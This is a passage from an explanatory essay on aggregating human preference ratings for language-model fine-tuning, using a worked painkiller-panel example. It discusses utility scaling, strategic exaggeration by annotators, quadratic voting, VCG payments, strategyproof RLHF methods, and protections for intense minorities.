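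Peitler and Schlag (2024) point out in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* that the theorem doesn't identify the weights w_i. Requiring equal weights doesn't help until everyone's utilities are on one scale, because doubling someone's utilities and halving her weight leaves the weighted sum unchanged. Relative to the original utilities, zero-one scaling gives each of the 85 ten times the weight of each of the 15. The scaled and unscaled sums both satisfy Harsanyi's conditions for these three responses, though B has the highest total in one and C in the other.

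Peitler and Schlag add further axioms to determine the weights. Their rule must respect unanimous preferences and ignore who holds which preference. One version of their theorem also requires that adding or removing an option never changes how society ranks the rest, provided that nobody finds it better or worse than all the rest. The only rule that satisfies these axioms is relative utilitarianism, which adds up utilities after zero-one scaling. This version scales utilities over only the options currently available, while a second version scales them over every possible option. Both proofs need at least 2n + 4 possible options for n people, which would be 204 for the painkiller panel.

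The two versions can choose differently even when a life is at stake. Peitler and Schlag borrow an example from the economist David Pearce, in which someone must choose between two options for five kindergarten children. Under the first, four children get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under the second, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If the scale covers only these two options, the first wins by 4 to 1. If it also covers conceivable options in which each of the other children dies, the second wins, because one extra toy then adds almost nothing to the other children's scores.

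But even the second version doesn't show that people's scales are comparable. Its axioms use only preferences between gambles, which are the same for someone who cares a lot and someone who cares a little if the ratios between their utility gaps match. Suppose the 15 annotators valued C at .50, B at .41 and A at .40. They would make the same choices between gambles over these responses as before, so scaling over the three gives the same totals of 55, 59 and 30. B has the highest total utility in this population, but not in the original one. Relative utilitarianism gives people equal influence because its axioms require it. That may be fair, but it doesn't show that people have equal amounts at stake.

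Maskin also objects that attitudes to risk are not strengths of preference. A cautious annotator may get a high utility for B because she refuses any gamble that could leave her with A, even if she likes B no more than a bolder annotator does. Maskin doubts that attitudes to risk should matter morally when the options themselves involve no risk.

### Exaggeration

When ratings are summed, annotators can gain by exaggerating, even with only two responses. Ten of the 85 annotators who slightly prefer B to C could reverse C's lead of 9.25 by rating B at 1 and C at 0. Limiting ratings to between 0 and 1 doesn't prevent this, and the 15 annotators who need C can barely exaggerate in return because they already use nearly the whole range. With three responses, if everyone stretched their ratings to fill the range, the totals would be the same as under zero-one scaling, and C would again come last.

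Zero-one scaling stops people from gaining influence by stretching their whole scale, but they can still misreport their scores for the options in the middle. B leads A by 4 points after scaling. Nine of the 55 annotators who like A best could reverse this by reporting that B is as bad as C, which would lower B's total by half a point each. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that any scaling method that respects unanimous preferences is vulnerable to lying, unless it makes one person a dictator.

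Maskin's case for inferring strength from rankings also depends on what an observer can verify. An observer can check whether someone prefers x to y by offering her the choice and seeing which one she takes. He knows of no such experiment for strength of preference, since offering gambles reveals attitudes to risk. This is a good reason to distrust reported strengths from people who want to influence the result. But rankings don't show how much the 15 annotators have at stake, and people can misreport them too. Several replies to Maskin try to make honest reporting worthwhile or argue that annotators have no reason to lie.

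### Budgets and payments

Quadratic voting lets people show how strongly they care about each decision by dividing a fixed budget of credits among them. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (2025) describes the rule as follows: spending v credits on a decision buys √v votes, so each additional vote takes more credits than the last. Suppose someone has 100 credits for two decisions, cares three times as much about the first, and is equally likely to affect the outcome of either with an extra vote. If each credit bought one vote, she would do best to spend them all on the first decision. Under quadratic voting, she does best to spend 90 on the first and 10 on the second. This buys about 9.5 and 3.2 votes, which match her 3-to-1 strength of preference.

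In general, a person's votes are proportional to their strengths divided by the square root of the sum of the squared strengths. Equal budgets therefore work much like dividing by the standard deviation. They give people a reason to report honestly which decisions matter more to them, but they treat everyone as caring equally overall.

*Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites a proof by Steven Lalley and Glen Weyl that, under idealised conditions, only quadratic prices make voting efficient across all distributions of people's values. It also reports weaknesses in quadratic voting. People can gain votes by using fake accounts, since 100 credits buy 10 votes in one account but 20 when split equally between four. Quadratic voting is also more vulnerable to bribery than linear voting, and it can lead better-informed voters to abstain.

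Payments can discourage exaggeration more directly. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, a person whose report changes the outcome pays an amount equal to what the others lose. Suppose the utilities in the panel are amounts of money and the choice is between B and C. One of the 85 could make B win by claiming that it was worth 1,000 to her. She would gain .05 but owe 9.30, the others' combined loss. If everyone reported honestly, no single report would change the outcome, so nobody would pay.

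In *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2025) adapt the VCG mechanism to people who can compare options but can't state amounts. They estimate each person's costs from K comparisons using the Bradley-Terry model. The most anyone can gain by lying shrinks roughly as 1/√K, so quadrupling the comparisons roughly halves it. But the method requires knowing how consistently each person chooses, and it assumes that utility can be expressed in money. They tested it on a simulated electricity market, not on a language model.

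*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also describes peer-prediction payments, which reward people based on how their answers relate to other people's when nobody can check whether the answers are true.

### Protection without payments

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) say that payments are often impractical and study what a developer can achieve without them. In their model, k annotators compare responses, and the developer estimates how much weight each annotator gives to various features of the text. With an existing method that maximises total welfare, one annotator can ruin the result by overstating a preference about a feature that nobody really cares about. But any method under which honest reporting is always an annotator's best strategy can deliver as little as 1/k of the best achievable welfare.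 With 100 annotators, that is 1%, though the typical loss may be smaller than in this worst case.

One proposal is to use the median annotator's weight for each feature. Under additional assumptions about which models the developer can train, this gives annotators little reason to lie and approaches the best total welfare as the number of annotators and comparisons grows. Exaggeration has limited effect because the median doesn't depend on how extreme the other reports are. For the choice between B and C, the median report favours B by .05, whatever the 15 say about C.

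*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* goes further and counts only which response each person prefers for each query. This removes any benefit from exaggerating, but it also ignores strong preferences that people report honestly.

In *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026), workers report how confident they are that one response is better, as a number between 0 and 1. A worker might exaggerate to gain influence, so the platform later checks the facts and gives more weight to workers who were accurate. Workers therefore do best by reporting honestly. This suits questions such as whether a road was congested, which can eventually be checked against traffic sensor data. The method can't verify strength of preference, because no sensor can measure how much an annotator values a warning about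 drug interactions.

### Annotators without a stake

A simpler reply is that most annotators have no reason to lie. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset in which 3,603 people in five countries gave their own opinions of a model's responses. A vendor paid them \$28 to \$90 an hour, depending on their education and country. None of them would earn more by pushing the model in a particular direction.

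However, people with nothing to gain from lying may also have little reason to think carefully. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that annotators who have no real opinion about routine content still rate it because the task requires them to. These ratings are honest, in that nobody is trying to manipulate the result, but they don't measure a preference. The paper recommends letting annotators say they are unsure.

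The reply is also weaker when the result will affect the annotators. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that annotators become strategic once they understand the aggregation rule and want to steer the model. *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that research on incentives typically assumes annotators are contracted professionals, whereas developers can also collect preferences from ordinary users. Developers most want to know the strength of users' preferences, but users also have the most to gain from exaggerating it.

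### Using ratings and rankings together

A developer can also collect both numbers and rankings, and look for scores that fit both. This builds on the separation-deviation model, which Dorit Hochbaum and Asaf Levin developed in the 2000s. Let s(x) be the group's score for x. The model chooses scores that minimise

$$\sum_i\sum_{x,y} f\Big(\big[s(x)-s(y)\big]-\big[u_i(x)-u_i(y)\big]\Big)+\sum_i\sum_x g\big(s(x)-u_i(x)\big)$$

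The first part penalises scores whose gaps differ from the gaps people reported. The second penalises scores that differ from the ratings. The functions f and g set the size of the penalties, and a computer can find the best scores efficiently if both are convex.

Using the gaps between each judge's scores, instead of the scores themselves, corrects for differences in leniency. If a strict judge gives two papers 3 and 5 and a lenient one gives them 7 and 9, both report a gap of 2. This doesn't correct for judges who spread their scores by different amounts, so the developer still has to assume that one point means the same strength of preference for every judge.

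Hochbaum and Moreno-Centeno (2021), in *Joint aggregation of cardinal and ordinal evaluations*, applied an extension of this model to a student paper competition held in 2007. There were 58 papers and 63 judges, and each judge rated and ranked only three to five papers. Their method minimises

$$\sum_i d_{\text{rating}}(u_i,s)+\sum_i d_{\text{ranking}}(R_i,\text{order of }s)$$

For each pair of items, the rating distance takes the absolute difference between the gap in a judge's ratings and the gap in the group's scores, then adds these up. The ranking distance counts reversed pairs, as Kemeny's rule does, and counts a tie on one side as half a reversal. Both distances run from 0 to 1 for each judge, so they have equal weight. Because counting reversals makes the problem NP-hard, Hochbaum and Moreno-Centeno replaced the count with a penalty that is easier to minimise. For a pair that a judge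 ranked x over y, the penalty is proportional to max(0, 1 − [s(x) − s(y)]), so it is zero when the group's score for x is at least one point higher than its score for y.

The combined scores had a total rating distance of 8.17, about 11% higher than the 7.36 for scores fitted to the ratings alone. Their ranking distance was 13.93, less than 1% higher than the 13.85 for the ranking fitted to the rankings alone.

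Two papers show how adding rankings changed the result. Paper 14 had an average rating of 5.6 and paper 54 an average of 5.5, and fitting the ratings alone put paper 14 ahead. But each paper had received a 5 from a judge for whom that score meant something different. It was low for paper 14's judge, whose ratings averaged 7.0, and high for paper 54's judge, whose ratings averaged 3.6. Fitting the ratings and rankings together put paper 54 ahead. Hochbaum and Moreno-Centeno consider this appropriate, though they had no independent measure of the papers' quality. A judge's low average may also mean that she received weak papers.

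This method wouldn't protect the 15 annotators who need C. Minimising absolute differences gives the median reported gap for each pair, and in the painkiller panel all three medians match the utilities of the 55 annotators who rank the options A-B-C. The ranking distance is also smallest for that order, so the combined method returns it. If the developer used only the ratings and minimised squared differences between gaps, the group's gaps would be the average reported gaps, and C would come first.

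### Should an intense minority prevail?

If C is the right answer for the painkiller panel, 15 people should get their way over the other 85. The argument is that each of the 15 gains .90 from having C instead of B, while each of the others loses only .05. Someone who didn't know which group she would belong to would choose C, because it has the highest average utility. Pearce's kindergarten example relies on the same intuition, with a minority of one.

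The objection to adding up the utilities is that it gives each of the 15 as much influence over this choice as 18 of the others, whatever the reason for their strong feelings. Suppose the 15 don't take any of the listed medicines but belong to a movement that opposes painkillers and wants every answer to dwell on their dangers. They could honestly report the same utilities of 1.00, .10 and 0. A strict utilitarian would still choose C, because the frustration of the 15 counts too. Someone who thinks that avoiding an injury should count for more than getting one's way would need to know people's reasons as well as their ratings. Giving more weight to strong feelings may also encourage groups to cultivate them.

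Most developers already side, in effect, with the majority even when the minority feels more strongly. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent deployments keep only the majority's choice on each pair, which discards the size of the minority as well as the strength of its preferences.

One approach in *Algorithmic Impact* is a compromise that maximises total welfare while limiting how much any person or group can lose. In the painkiller panel, for example, only C would remain if nobody could end up more than .50 below her favourite response. This limit would protect the 15 without giving extra influence to small groups whose losses stay within it.

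But a limit that depends on reported utilities gives people another reason to exaggerate. If one of the 55 claimed that A was worth 1 to her and C worth 0, no response would satisfy the rule. A limit on a group's average loss is harder for one person to exploit, but the developer then has to decide in advance which groups to protect.
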